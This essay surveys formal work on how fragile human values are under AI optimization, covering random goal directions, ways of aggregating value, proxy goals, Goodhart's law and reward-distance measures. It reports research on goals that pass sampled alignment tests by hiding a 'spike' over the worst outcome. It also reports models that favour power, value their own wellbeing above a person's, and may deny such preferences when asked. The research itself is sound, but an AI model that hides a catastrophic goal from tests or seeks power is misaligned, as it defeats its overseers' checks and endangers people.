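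Worse cases are possible when there are more goods. Suppose people care equally about 99 goods and not at all about a hundredth, and an agent's goal is the same except that it puts very slightly more weight on the hundredth good than on any other. The agent spends everything on the hundredth good, even though the cosine similarity between its goal and human values is 0.995. Only about 4 in 10¹⁰¹ random directions come that close to human values.

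*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* proves a more general version for goals that value everything people value but trade the parts off differently. At some outcomes, no attribute can rise without another falling. If people rate any of these outcomes very low, some goal of this kind ranks that outcome highest. In the paper's example, an agent running a restaurant values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but may still give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. That agent's goal is not a weighted sum, so the theorem covers many goals that an angle can't describe.

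A random goal does better under a budget than in the ball model if the budget can buy only things people want. When the options are medicine, food and fireworks, a random goal is equally likely to put the most weight on any of the three, so on average it achieves 70% of the best value. Adding 997 goods that people consider worthless lowers the average to 0.2%.

### Weights that are all positive

Near-orthogonality depends on the weights being as likely to be negative as positive. If both vectors have only positive weights, every product in the sum is positive, so nothing cancels. In many dimensions, the cosine similarity of two such random vectors is close to the square of the average weight, divided by the average squared weight. For weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that is (1/4)/(1/3), or 0.75, an angle of 41 degrees. At d = 100, the similarity typically deviates from 0.75 by only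 about 0.03.

The average similarity depends on how unequal the weights are. *Random points in a high-dimensional orthant* repeats its simulation using the absolute values of bell-curve weights and gets an average of 0.639, close to the limit of 2/π (0.637). If the weights typically differ from their average by only 10%, the similarity is about 0.99. If a few weights are very large and the rest tiny, it can fall close to zero.

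A cosine similarity of 0.75 between an AI system's goal and human values would be no evidence of alignment if both sets of weights were positive by construction. The relevant comparison is with the similarity that random positive weights would give. Having all positive weights is still a strong constraint, since at d = 100 only a fraction 8×10⁻³¹ of possible directions satisfy it.

How much value this similarity preserves depends again on what the agent can do. In the ball model, it preserves 75% of the value. Under a fixed budget, subtracting the averages brings the typical similarity back to about zero. The agent's favourite good is then random relative to what people value, so with weights drawn uniformly at random for a hundred goods, it gets about half of the best value. If each good has its own limit and no good competes with another, all positive goals lead to the same outcome, because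 every agent produces as much of everything as it can.

### Indifference, harm and trained goals

Two goals at right angles are unrelated, not opposed. Goals that strongly oppose human values are exactly as rare as goals that strongly agree with them. At d = 100, a fraction 5×10⁻⁸ of random goals have a cosine similarity below −0.5 with human values. In the ball model, an agent with a random goal may change the world enormously while leaving it about as good as before by human standards.

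An argument that such an agent would be dangerous needs another premise, usually that the agent would compete with people for resources. Suppose people live off a hundred units of land and energy, and an agent takes ninety of them for a project that people value at zero. Its goal is at right angles to theirs, but they lose 90% of what they had. The loss depends on how much the agent can take and whether its goal gives it any reason not to. The premise is plausible for a very capable agent, because land and energy are useful for almost any project, but it doesn't follow from any result about angles.

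*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether language models prefer outcomes that would give an AI more power. The researchers had models choose between pairs of described outcomes, fitted a utility to each outcome, and compared these utilities with how much power each outcome would give. The models moderately favoured non-coercive power, and this did not change consistently with capability. More capable models were more averse to coercive power. The models are now old and were choosing between written descriptions, so the results are weak evidence about what a much stronger agent would do with real resources.

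The same experiments are evidence against treating trained goals as random draws. The researchers listed each model's utilities as a vector and computed the cosine similarity for every pair of models. The similarity rose substantially with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and this held across different families of models. Independent random directions would not show this pattern. The researchers suspect it arises because developers use overlapping collections of text for pre-training, the first stage of training.

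Models that agree with one another may still disagree with people. The researchers also calculated exchange rates, or how much of one thing a model would give up for another. These rates are the ratios between weights that a goal's direction describes. OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

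## Deciding whether near misses count

GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives is one bad trade-off in a goal that may match human values in most other respects. A rule that requires a match on every dimension rejects such a goal, just as it rejects one that matches on none. If the rule instead allows misses on a few dimensions, the acceptable fraction of goals depends on how many misses it allows.

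### Counting goals with a few misses

In the reference case of ten dimensions with a tolerance of 0.1, a random goal passes on all ten with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The probability that it misses on one particular dimension and passes on the other nine is 0.9 × 0.1⁹. It could miss on any of the ten, so the probability of exactly one miss is 9×10⁻⁹. There are 45 ways to choose two dimensions to miss, and allowing up to two misses raises the acceptable fraction to about 4×10⁻⁷.

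If the dimensions are independent and equally strict, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly j misses is C(d, j) × (1 − ε)^j × ε^(d−j), where C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j dimensions out of d. The acceptable fraction is the sum of these probabilities from j = 0 up to the number of misses allowed.

Allowing misses raises the fraction of acceptable goals far more when tolerances are loose. With a hundred dimensions at a tolerance of 0.9, the fraction is 2.7×10⁻⁵ if a goal may not miss on any dimension and 58% if it may miss on up to ten. The table uses the same tolerance and allows misses on a fixed share of the dimensions.

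| Share of dimensions a goal may miss | d = 20 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 2.7×10⁻⁵ | 1.7×10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 5% | 39% | 5.8% | 6×10⁻⁹ |
| 10% | 68% | 58% | 53% |
| 15% | 87% | 96% | 99.99997% |

On average, a random goal misses on a share 1 − ε of its dimensions, which is 10% here. With many dimensions, nearly every goal's share of misses is close to that average. So if the permitted share of misses exceeds 1 − ε, the fraction of acceptable goals rises towards 100% as dimensions are added. Below that threshold, the fraction still shrinks exponentially, but more slowly than when no misses are permitted. Regions that limit the average error have a threshold for the same reason.

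For strict tolerances, no reasonable rule can meet the threshold. At a tolerance of 0.1, a rule would have to forgive misses on more than 90% of dimensions, which would accept goals that are wrong on almost every dimension. Forgiving ten misses out of a hundred raises the acceptable fraction from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 6×10⁻⁷⁸, but a random draw would still, in practice, never succeed.

Counting misses also treats them all alike. If a goal may miss on 15 of 100 dimensions, those can include boredom or conscious experience, and each miss can be as large as the scale allows. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's examples would want to mark some dimensions as critical and forgive misses only on the rest. If ten of the hundred dimensions are critical and a goal may miss on up to ten of the others, the fraction of acceptable goals at a tolerance of 0.9 is 25%. With fifty critical dimensions, it is about 0.5%. The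 fraction still shrinks exponentially with the number of critical dimensions, while the others have little effect.

The number of critical dimensions depends on whose values they are. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, points out that some people care mainly about preventing something, such as suffering. They would be fairly content with a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks, so they could accept misses on nearly every other dimension.

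### Sums, products and weakest links

Whether a goal that misses on one dimension is still acceptable depends on how the dimensions combine into overall value. Suppose the resulting world gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of d dimensions, and it scores 0 on one and 1 on the rest. If overall value is the average of the scores, that world has a value of 1 − 1/d. If overall value is the product of the scores, or the lowest score, as in the toy model with a hundred components such as friendship and autonomy, its value is 0.

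The table applies the three rules to four possible worlds with ten dimensions.

| Scores | Sum (scaled to 1) | Product | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on nine dimensions, 0 on the tenth | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 on nine dimensions, 0.5 on the tenth | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on all ten | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 on all ten | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

The product and weakest-link rules both give zero value to a world that loses one dimension entirely, but they differ on small shortfalls. Under the weakest-link rule, a world that scores 0.9 on every dimension is worth 0.9 however many dimensions there are. Under the product rule, it is worth 0.35 with ten dimensions and 2.7×10⁻⁵ with a hundred. Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom doesn't help us choose between the rules, because that mind loses one dimension entirely and keeps the others. Choosing would require judging a world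 that falls slightly short on every dimension.

### The product of N factors

*No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, uses a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of N independent random factors between 0 and 1. The expected product is 2^(−N), while the expected average of the factors is 0.5 for every N. As N grows, nearly every future has an average close to 0.5 and a product close to zero, so a future can have a respectable average and still be worth almost nothing.

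With five factors, the median future is worth about 0.009. The expected value is higher, at 0.03, because a few very good futures raise it. Each added factor divides the median by about 2.7.

These figures assume the factors are independent. If all five always took the same value, the expected product would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, although each factor would still average 0.5. Anything that makes good scores occur together, such as a society that is careful about every question or an AI system that has learned human values as a whole, therefore raises the expected value even if no factor's average rises.

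These results also assume that small shortfalls compound. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product, ranks futures in the same order and is also zero whenever any factor is zero. But its expected value is 0.40 with five factors, and it levels off at about 0.37 as factors are added. The future at the 75th percentile scores 0.51, against 0.034 for the product. So a rule under which one total loss makes a future worthless need not make the typical future worthless as the number of factors grows, because small shortfalls must also compound for that to happen.

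The difference is more than a choice of units, because Forethought defines amounts of value by gambles. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. Suppose a future scores 0.8 on all five factors. If value is the product, this future is worth 0.33, so it is as good as a 33% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. If value is the geometric mean, the gamble would need an 80% chance of the best feasible future. Many people who like the idea that values multiply would probably refuse to trade this future for the first gamble.

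### Why value might multiply

Forethought argues that many moral outlooks regard today's world as badly spoiled by a single large flaw, although they disagree about which one. Opponents of abortion point to the more than 70 million abortions a year, and communists point to capitalism. For people who care about animals, the misery of tens of billions of farmed animals may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. A rich and contented society could keep flaws like these, because its members might not notice them.

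*How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the essay, lists a dozen questions, besides how many people there should be, that a future society could get wrong. They include how to treat digital beings, how to divide resources in space and how to weigh happiness against suffering. The summary argues that a mistake on just one could lose most of the achievable value. If the thirteen questions were independent factors in the toy model, the expected value would be about 1/8,000.

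Another reason is that some goods seem to need one another. A future of happy, free clones would lack diversity, and a future of happy, diverse engineered drones would lack freedom. Under total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, even an enormous population is worth almost nothing if its members are the wrong kind of being, because its value is its size multiplied by its quality.

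Forethought also points to things that people value as means to other ends. Wealth is roughly lognormal, the distribution that results from multiplying many independent factors, and people who do well on every factor end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. Wellbeing may be similar. Someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money but severe depression may have a life closer to the median than to the best.

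These examples support the claim that one flaw can do great damage, but they are weaker evidence that the dimensions of value multiply. The wealth example shows how causes combine to produce something people want, but the things people want may combine into value differently. The depression example fits multiplication, but it also fits a weakest-link rule or a sum with a very large weight on mental health.

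### Why near misses might cost less

Goods can partly replace one another, which economists often represent by raising each score to a power ρ, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 1/ρ. At ρ = 1, the goods are perfect substitutes and the result is the ordinary average. The result approaches the geometric mean as ρ approaches 0, and the lowest score as ρ becomes very negative.

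With ten dimensions, a world that is perfect on nine and scores 0 on the tenth has a value of 0.9 at ρ = 1, 0.81 at ρ = 0.5, 0.35 at ρ = 0.1, and 0 when ρ is 0 or negative. One value of ρ for the whole list is unlikely to be right, because losing fishing or snorkeling would presumably remove little of the value, and losing conscious experience nearly all of it.

Diminishing returns also matter, because they lead an agent to spread its resources. In the budget example, people weighted medicine, food and fireworks at 10, 9 and 2, while an agent with weights of 8, 8 and 9 spent everything on fireworks and got 20% of the best value. Suppose instead that people and the agent both value each good by its weight times the logarithm of the amount spent. Each would then divide the budget in proportion to the weights, so the agent would spend 64% on medicine and food. People would value the result as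 much as 83% of the budget divided according to their own weights.

This is equivalent to a multiplicative rule, since a weighted sum of logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as a weighted product. Misjudging a weight does little harm, but an agent that put no weight on food would buy none, and the outcome would be as bad as possible. Whether a near miss is a misjudged weight or an omitted concern may therefore matter more than how many dimensions it affects.

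A third objection is that value might have an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, considers views on which value rises with total wellbeing but levels off, as the function tanh does. On a tanh curve, 1.47 units of wellbeing give 90% of the maximum value, and ten times as much wellbeing gives almost all of it. A future that lost nine tenths of its potential wellbeing could therefore be nearly as good as possible.

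MacAskill and Assadi reject this as a general escape from fragility. The limit would have to be low enough for most futures to come close to it, yet high enough that the world isn't already there. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains many other civilisations, humanity's contribution covers only a tiny part of the curve. That part is almost straight, so value would grow almost in proportion to resources.

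Forethought points out that even a small amount of something bad can cause a large loss of value on views where missing most goods matters little. Suppose goods and bads are measured on separate curves that level off at the same height, and that one star system of flourishing people is enough to get more than halfway up the curve for goods. A civilisation across 10²² stars that devotes one star system to something terrible then gets more than halfway up the curve for bads, and so loses more than half of the achievable value.

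Subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the curve avoids this, but has its own odd consequence. If a million galaxies of suffering were balanced by just enough happiness to cancel it, adding one happy star system would make the future mostly great. Forethought concludes that few plausible moral views are easygoing about what counts as a near-best future. The argument seems strong for views that compare futures on a cosmic scale, but it doesn't settle how much a miss matters to someone who would be satisfied with far less.

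The future might also contain many groups with different values, each controlling some of the resources. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the total value of such a future could lie anywhere between almost nothing and almost the maximum. The values of the territories would add together, even if the factors within each territory multiplied. If a hundred equal territories each drew their own five factors in the toy model, the total would nearly always be between 2% and 5% of the value of a perfect future. The expected value would be the same as before, but a complete loss and a nearly perfect result would both become extremely unlikely.

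Carlsmith hasn't seen a strong argument that a world of many competing agents is reassuring in this respect when none of them shares one's own values, though he notes that many people find it so. He is more hopeful about agents whose wants are easy to satisfy. If an AI system got 99% of its possible satisfaction from a small amount of resources and cared even a little about other people's values, it might leave a great deal for everyone else.

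### Two standards of acceptability

Much of this disagreement comes from using different standards. Forethought calls a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and mostly great if it has at least 50%. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle for reducing risk uses a lower bar, an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

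In the toy model, the share of futures that count as acceptable depends heavily on where the threshold is set. With five factors, the product at the 99.99th percentile is 0.64, and the table gives the share of futures that reach various fractions of that value.

| Minimum share of the best feasible value | Share of futures that qualify |
|---|---|
| 90% (near-best) | 0.03% |
| 50% (mostly great) | 0.6% |
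| 10% | 14% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 86% |

Forethought calls a moral view fussy if fewer than about 1% of futures would be mostly great without a serious effort to bring about the best outcomes. By that test, the toy model becomes fussy at five factors, because the share is still about 1.5% with four. But people may make such an effort. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares great futures to aircraft, which are rare among the possible shapes of metal but common in practice because people try to build them.

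The lower rows are only a stand-in for avoiding catastrophe, because an outcome with a small share of the best feasible value need not be bad in ordinary terms. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people at peace on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it. If value grows in proportion to resources, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, because 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

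In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren and could still be far better than today's world. A test for catastrophe should therefore compare a future with extinction or with the present, not with the best possible future.

A future can also meet one of Forethought's thresholds and miss another. In one example with three moral views, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on each of the two views that have an upper limit on value and 0.0001 on the one that doesn't. Weighting the views equally gives 0.53, which counts as mostly great but not near-best. Forethought adds that averaging this way means assuming, arbitrarily, that going from extinction to the best feasible future matters equally on all three views.

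The same holds for an AI system's goal. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, accepts that a powerful system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could would create a world of almost no value. He thinks developers should instead build a system that follows instructions and turns down chances to resist shutdown or seize power. A system with a somewhat distorted idea of human flourishing would fail as an unchecked ruler of the future, but it could still be a safe assistant. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which misread some odd pictures that no person would, yet work well enough for real use.

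An argument switches standards if it calculates the acceptable fraction with near-best tolerances and then concludes that nearly all goals lead to catastrophe. But the lower standard isn't automatically safe. A system may want some long-term outcome badly enough to find a harmful plan that its scruples don't rule out. Even an agent that values everything people value can sacrifice one good entirely to get more of another, like the one running the restaurant. Carlsmith himself thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI systems with strange motives to refuse power.

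## Testing a nearly right goal under strong optimization

Goals close to human values are acceptable only if they lead to outcomes that people would rate nearly as highly as the best ones. Whether they do depends on what kind of error a goal contains and how hard the agent optimizes for it.

### When a small error stays small

Let U(x) be the value that people place on an outcome x, and V(x) the value that an AI system places on it. Suppose U and V never differ by more than δ on any feasible outcome. The AI system picks a, its own favourite, while people would have picked b. Three inequalities limit the damage:

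- U(a) ≥ V(a) − δ, because U and V differ by at most δ.
- V(a) ≥ V(b), because a is the AI system's favourite.
- V(b) ≥ U(b) − δ, because U and V differ by at most δ.

Together they give U(a) ≥ U(b) − 2δ, so the AI system's choice is at most 2δ worse than the best outcome. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1, however many outcomes there are and however powerful the system is. The bound is tight, because if people rate two outcomes 0.6 and 0.5 and the AI system rates both 0.55, it may pick the worse one and lose the full 0.1.

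The proof uses the error at only two outcomes, the best one and the chosen one. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026), which analyzes interventions during AI training, notes that a loss can come from underrating the best option or overrating the chosen one. If the best outcome is more than 2δ better than every other, no error of size δ can change the choice, so the loss is zero. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proves this for systems that choose among candidates by predicted value.

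Small errors on many value dimensions need not add up to a large δ. Suppose the value of an outcome is a weighted average of its scores on d dimensions, with each score between 0 and 1, and the agent gets every weight wrong by a tenth of its correct value. The loss can't exceed the sum of the errors in the weights, which is 0.1 whether d is 10 or 10,000. Weights this accurate fill a share of the space that shrinks exponentially with d, but an agent with any of them loses at most 0.1.

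The bound is useful only if 2δ is small compared with the range of feasible outcomes. In the budget example, the agent slightly overrates the one worthless good out of a hundred. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1 and each good is scored by its share of the budget, the errors in the agent's weights add up to about 0.02, so its loss is at most about 0.02. But the best possible score is only about 0.01, and the agent loses all of it.

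### Agreement on most outcomes

Developers can't check every outcome, so they usually measure how often an AI system agrees with people, or how large its errors are on average. A good score on either measure doesn't rule out a very large error on some outcome.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Winter Cross and colleagues model developers who deploy an agent once its ratings of outcomes pass an alignment test. The agent then optimizes the world according to those ratings. They call a set of ratings catastrophic if optimizing for it eventually reduces the value people get to its minimum, whatever the starting point or optimization method.

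Their simplest model has a finite number of outcomes, rated from 0 to 1, and a test that limits the share of outcomes on which the agent and people disagree. If people rate no outcome 1 and don't rate all outcomes the same, a catastrophic agent can pass any test that permits even one disagreement. In the proof, the agent gives a 1 to the outcome people like least and rates every other outcome as people do.

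In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People rate the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the setting rated 0 makes the trains crash. An agent that agrees about the other three settings but rates the crash at 1 will choose the crash. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so twenty switches give more than a million, and the agent can agree with people about all but one of them and still crash the trains. The share of settings on which a safe test can allow disagreement therefore falls exponentially with the number of switches, which are features of the world rather than dimensions of human value.

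The result is milder if people regard some outcomes as perfect. As long as people's ratings take at least three different values, a catastrophic agent must be wrong about every perfect outcome and at least one other. So if 1% of outcomes are perfect, a test that allows disagreement on at most 1% of outcomes excludes every catastrophic agent, though an agent that passes can still bring about an imperfect outcome.

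Whether the error matters depends on how hard the agent optimizes. Cross and colleagues represent optimizing power with a number k. One of their optimizers multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by e raised to the power of k times the agent's rating, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a million outcomes start out equally likely, and people rate them 0, 0.000001, 0.000002 and so on up to 0.999999. The agent gives every outcome the same rating as people do, except the worst, which it rates 1.

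| Optimizing power k | Average value to people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00005 |

Over a wide range, more power improves this agent's choices, because nearly everything it rates highly is good. The single error dominates its choices only once the agent can tell a rating of 1 from a rating of 0.999999. Someone who watched the agent up to k = 1,000 would have no reason to expect this.

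### A spike over the worst outcome

With finitely many outcomes, a single rating can change without affecting its neighbours, which might seem to make the problem too easy. The second model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* prevents this by making each outcome a point in the n-dimensional cube [0,1]^n, where n is the number of ways the world can vary, and requiring ratings to change continuously across the cube. Ratings must also reach both 0 and 1 somewhere. The alignment test samples outcomes and requires the agent's ratings to be within α of people's on all but a small share β.

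However strict α and β are, and whatever people value, some catastrophic agent passes. The proof builds one in three steps:

1. Start with people's own ratings and trim the extremes. If α is 0.01, raise every rating below 0.005 to 0.005 and lower every rating above 0.995 to 0.995. No rating moves by more than half of what the test allows.
2. At the outcome people like least, add a narrow spike that rises to 1. This is now the only outcome that the agent rates at 1.
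3. At some other outcome, add a narrow dip down to 0, so that the agent's ratings still use the whole scale.

The agent's ratings pass the test everywhere except in the spike and the dip. If both are narrow enough that the test samples them at a rate below β, the agent passes overall. Strong optimization then drives the world towards the tip of the spike, where people's rating is 0.

In one dimension, such a spike must be thin. If the test samples uniformly and β is one in a million, the spike and the dip can each be at most half a millionth of the range wide. In ten dimensions, each can have a radius of 0.21 and span 42% of the range on every axis, and together they still fill less than a millionth of the cube. In a hundred dimensions, a spike half as wide as the range fills about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the cube. Random testing can therefore miss a large error for the same geometric reason that acceptable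 goals are rare.

A spike that wide is at least easier to find by searching. Testers could ask people about the outcomes the agent rates highest, instead of sampling at random. A test that includes the worst outcome with some fixed probability can also exclude agents that drive value all the way to zero. Cross and colleagues point out that this guarantee is weak, because other agents can still pass and bring value as close to zero as you like.

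### Values that the goal leaves out

People often leave something they care about out of a goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose goal includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another. If the agent's optimization settles on an outcome, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible level.

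An agent that has finished optimizing leaves every missing attribute at its minimum. If one were higher, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, and do better by its own standard. The agent's goal need not penalize the missing attributes, since each one takes up resources that the agent can use elsewhere.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 on each, for a total of 20. Suppose a chronological feed starts with scores of 3, 4, 6 and 6, a total of 19. If the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure, those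 two scores rise to about 7.1 each. If scores can't go below 0, the other two fall to 0 and the total drops to 14.1.

An attribute missing from the goal can reach its minimum without disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for conditions under which optimizing an incomplete goal makes outcomes arbitrarily bad. Their main condition, compactness, roughly means that the feasible outcomes better than a given standard form a bounded set. If this condition holds and at least one missing attribute can fall low enough, optimization eventually pushes value below any given level.

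The philosopher Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong. Suppose people care about happiness x and beauty y, and the total value is x + y. Neither can go below 0, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best outcome has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An agent that cares only about happiness raises it to about 4.25 and lets beauty fall to 0, for a total of 4.25.

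The agent does harm if both features start at 3, because the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but it does some good if both start at 2, because the total rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't be what makes proxy goals harmful. The lower limit on beauty limits the damage. If beauty could fall to −5, the agent would push it there, and the total would be about −0.7.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every scale of value that has a lower limit. Neth replaces x + y with a function that squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1 but keeps outcomes in the same order. People and the agent would make the same choices as before, and the same proxy would do the same harm, but compactness fails. So a proxy goal can be harmful even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

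He proposes two conditions in place of compactness. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best outcome has at least one missing feature above its minimum, so an agent that drives all the missing features to their minimum can't reach a best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some missing feature is now above its minimum and every feasible outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. In that case, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

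In the example, Minimal Balance holds whatever the starting point. Actual Balance holds if both features start at 3 but fails if they start at 2. Actual Balance seems more useful for judging real systems, because the present is a more natural standard than perfection. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of outcomes, and Minimal Balance needs only a set of best outcomes, so neither requires a precise scale for value.

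The value lost by omitting a feature depends on how the features combine. In a version of the example with ten features, the sum of 2 raised to each feature is at most 100. If value is the sum of the features, an agent that ignores one drives it to 0, but the total falls only from 33.2 to 31.1, a loss of 6%. If value were the product of the features, the same omission would destroy all of it. Neth's results describe only where optimization ends, not how long it takes to get there.

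### Values that the goal weighs differently

An agent can also care about everything people care about and still make bad trade-offs. The restaurant agent that gives up customer satisfaction to serve more meals is an example. Neth had noted that the model of missing attributes doesn't cover such goals, but the third model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* does. Call an outcome efficient if no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the set of possible outcomes is bounded, a goal of this kind can drive people's value to a given level or below if and only if at least one efficient outcome is that bad by their standards.

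The restaurant has a fixed budget, so if it buys expensive ingredients, it serves fewer but better meals. Its efficient outcomes form a curve, and at one end of that curve it serves as many meals as it can and nobody is satisfied. The agent has accurate data on both attributes and wants more of each, but it may still rank that end point highest. Knowing that the agent cares about both attributes therefore isn't enough to rule out a disaster.

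The guarantee still has some value, because the agent will at least reach an efficient outcome and won't waste resources. Such a goal can lead to the worst possible outcome only if some outcome is neither better nor worse than any other on every attribute at once, which Cross and colleagues call possible but not very natural.

Ordinary errors in the weights do much less harm than worst-case errors. In Neth's two-feature example, an agent that weighs happiness twice as heavily as beauty reaches a total of 6.47 out of a possible 6.64, or 97%. If it weighs happiness nine times as heavily, it still reaches 78%. The losses are this small because each further gain in happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last.

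This difference between the typical case and the worst case applies to all three models. Cross and colleagues say they prove only that catastrophic agents exist among those that pass the test, not that training is likely to produce one. They describe the agent with the spike as not particularly natural, and expect the most natural agents that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They suggest estimating the probability of catastrophe with a distribution that favours simple goals, though the estimate would then depend on the reference machine.

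In the world with a million outcomes, suppose training gives the agent the correct rating for every outcome except one, chosen at random, which gets a random rating between 0 and 1. The chance that this puts a wrong outcome on top is about one in a million, and the chance that it puts the worst outcome on top is about one in a trillion. A single random error therefore almost never matters, although one that put the worst outcome on top would be fatal.

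### Measuring how far apart two goals are

When an agent acts over many steps, small errors at each step can add up. In reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them for what they do, developers write down or learn a reward function that scores each step. They usually discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. If two reward functions differ by at most δ at every step, their discounted totals differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), so the loss from optimizing the wrong one is at most twice that. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 points out of a possible 100. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also derives its bound from the largest difference between two reward functions.

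The largest difference between two reward functions can also be misleading. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward function by a large number moves it far from the original, although the two rank all behaviour identically. A reward function with tiny values is close to its negative, but the two rank all behaviour in opposite orders. Measuring accuracy on a set of test cases doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent that optimizes the learned function will move towards cases the test did not cover.

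Like Karwowski and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues first remove the parts of each reward function that can't affect how it ranks behaviour, such as a bonus that the agent gets for entering a situation and loses on leaving it. They then scale both functions to the same size and measure the distance between them. This distance sets an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, while a large one means that some way of optimizing the wrong function would cause a large loss. Any other measure that sets both limits must agree with theirs up to constant factors.

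*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank behaviour in nearly the same order, to 1, when they rank it in nearly the opposite order. Almost all reward functions are about 0.5 away from any given one, as one would expect given that random directions are nearly orthogonal. The distance also depends on the environment, so two goals can be close in one setting and far apart in another.

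### Stopping early

The distance between a proxy and the true goal matters more as optimization gets stronger. Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They blended a true reward function with a random one in different proportions to make proxies at different distances from the true reward. They then optimized each proxy more and more strongly and measured the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

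Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. Optimization moves the agent through the solid of possible behaviours in the direction of the proxy. If the proxy is less than 90 degrees from the true reward, this first stretch always increases the true reward. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, it can't continue straight, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy. That direction can point away from the true reward.

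This explanation suggests a rule for when to stop optimizing the proxy. If developers know that the true reward is at most θ degrees from the proxy, the agent can safely continue as long as the proxy's rate of increase per unit of distance moved is more than sin θ times the maximum possible rate. For an angle of 10 degrees, it should stop when the rate falls to 17% of the maximum, and for 30 degrees, when it falls to half. In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If developers underestimate the angle, the rule's protection can fail completely.

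Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest repeatedly changing the goal instead. At each step, people would give the agent a goal covering the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources each requires. The paper proves that this yields steady improvement if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. If the agent can also hold every attribute outside the current goal constant, a version of the procedure converges to the best outcome.

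Neth replies that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about, while this procedure requires them to know how much each attribute matters at every step. He considers the simpler rule of stopping as soon as things get worse and then looking for a better proxy, which needs only a rough sense of whether things are improving. But damage may appear late or have a cause other than the proxy, and the rule works for an AI system only if the system lets people switch it off.

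### How extreme the optimization has to be

The claim that human values are fragile is usually about extreme optimization. Carlsmith describes it as the idea that optimizing very hard for slightly wrong values tends to produce a worthless outcome, and he finds the best formal support for it in a version of Goodhart's law. The wrong values and the right ones may be correlated among the outcomes a weak agent can reach, but a stronger agent searches a much larger space, where the correlation may disappear. If it does, the outcome the agent ranks highest is no better by human standards than a random one, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless.

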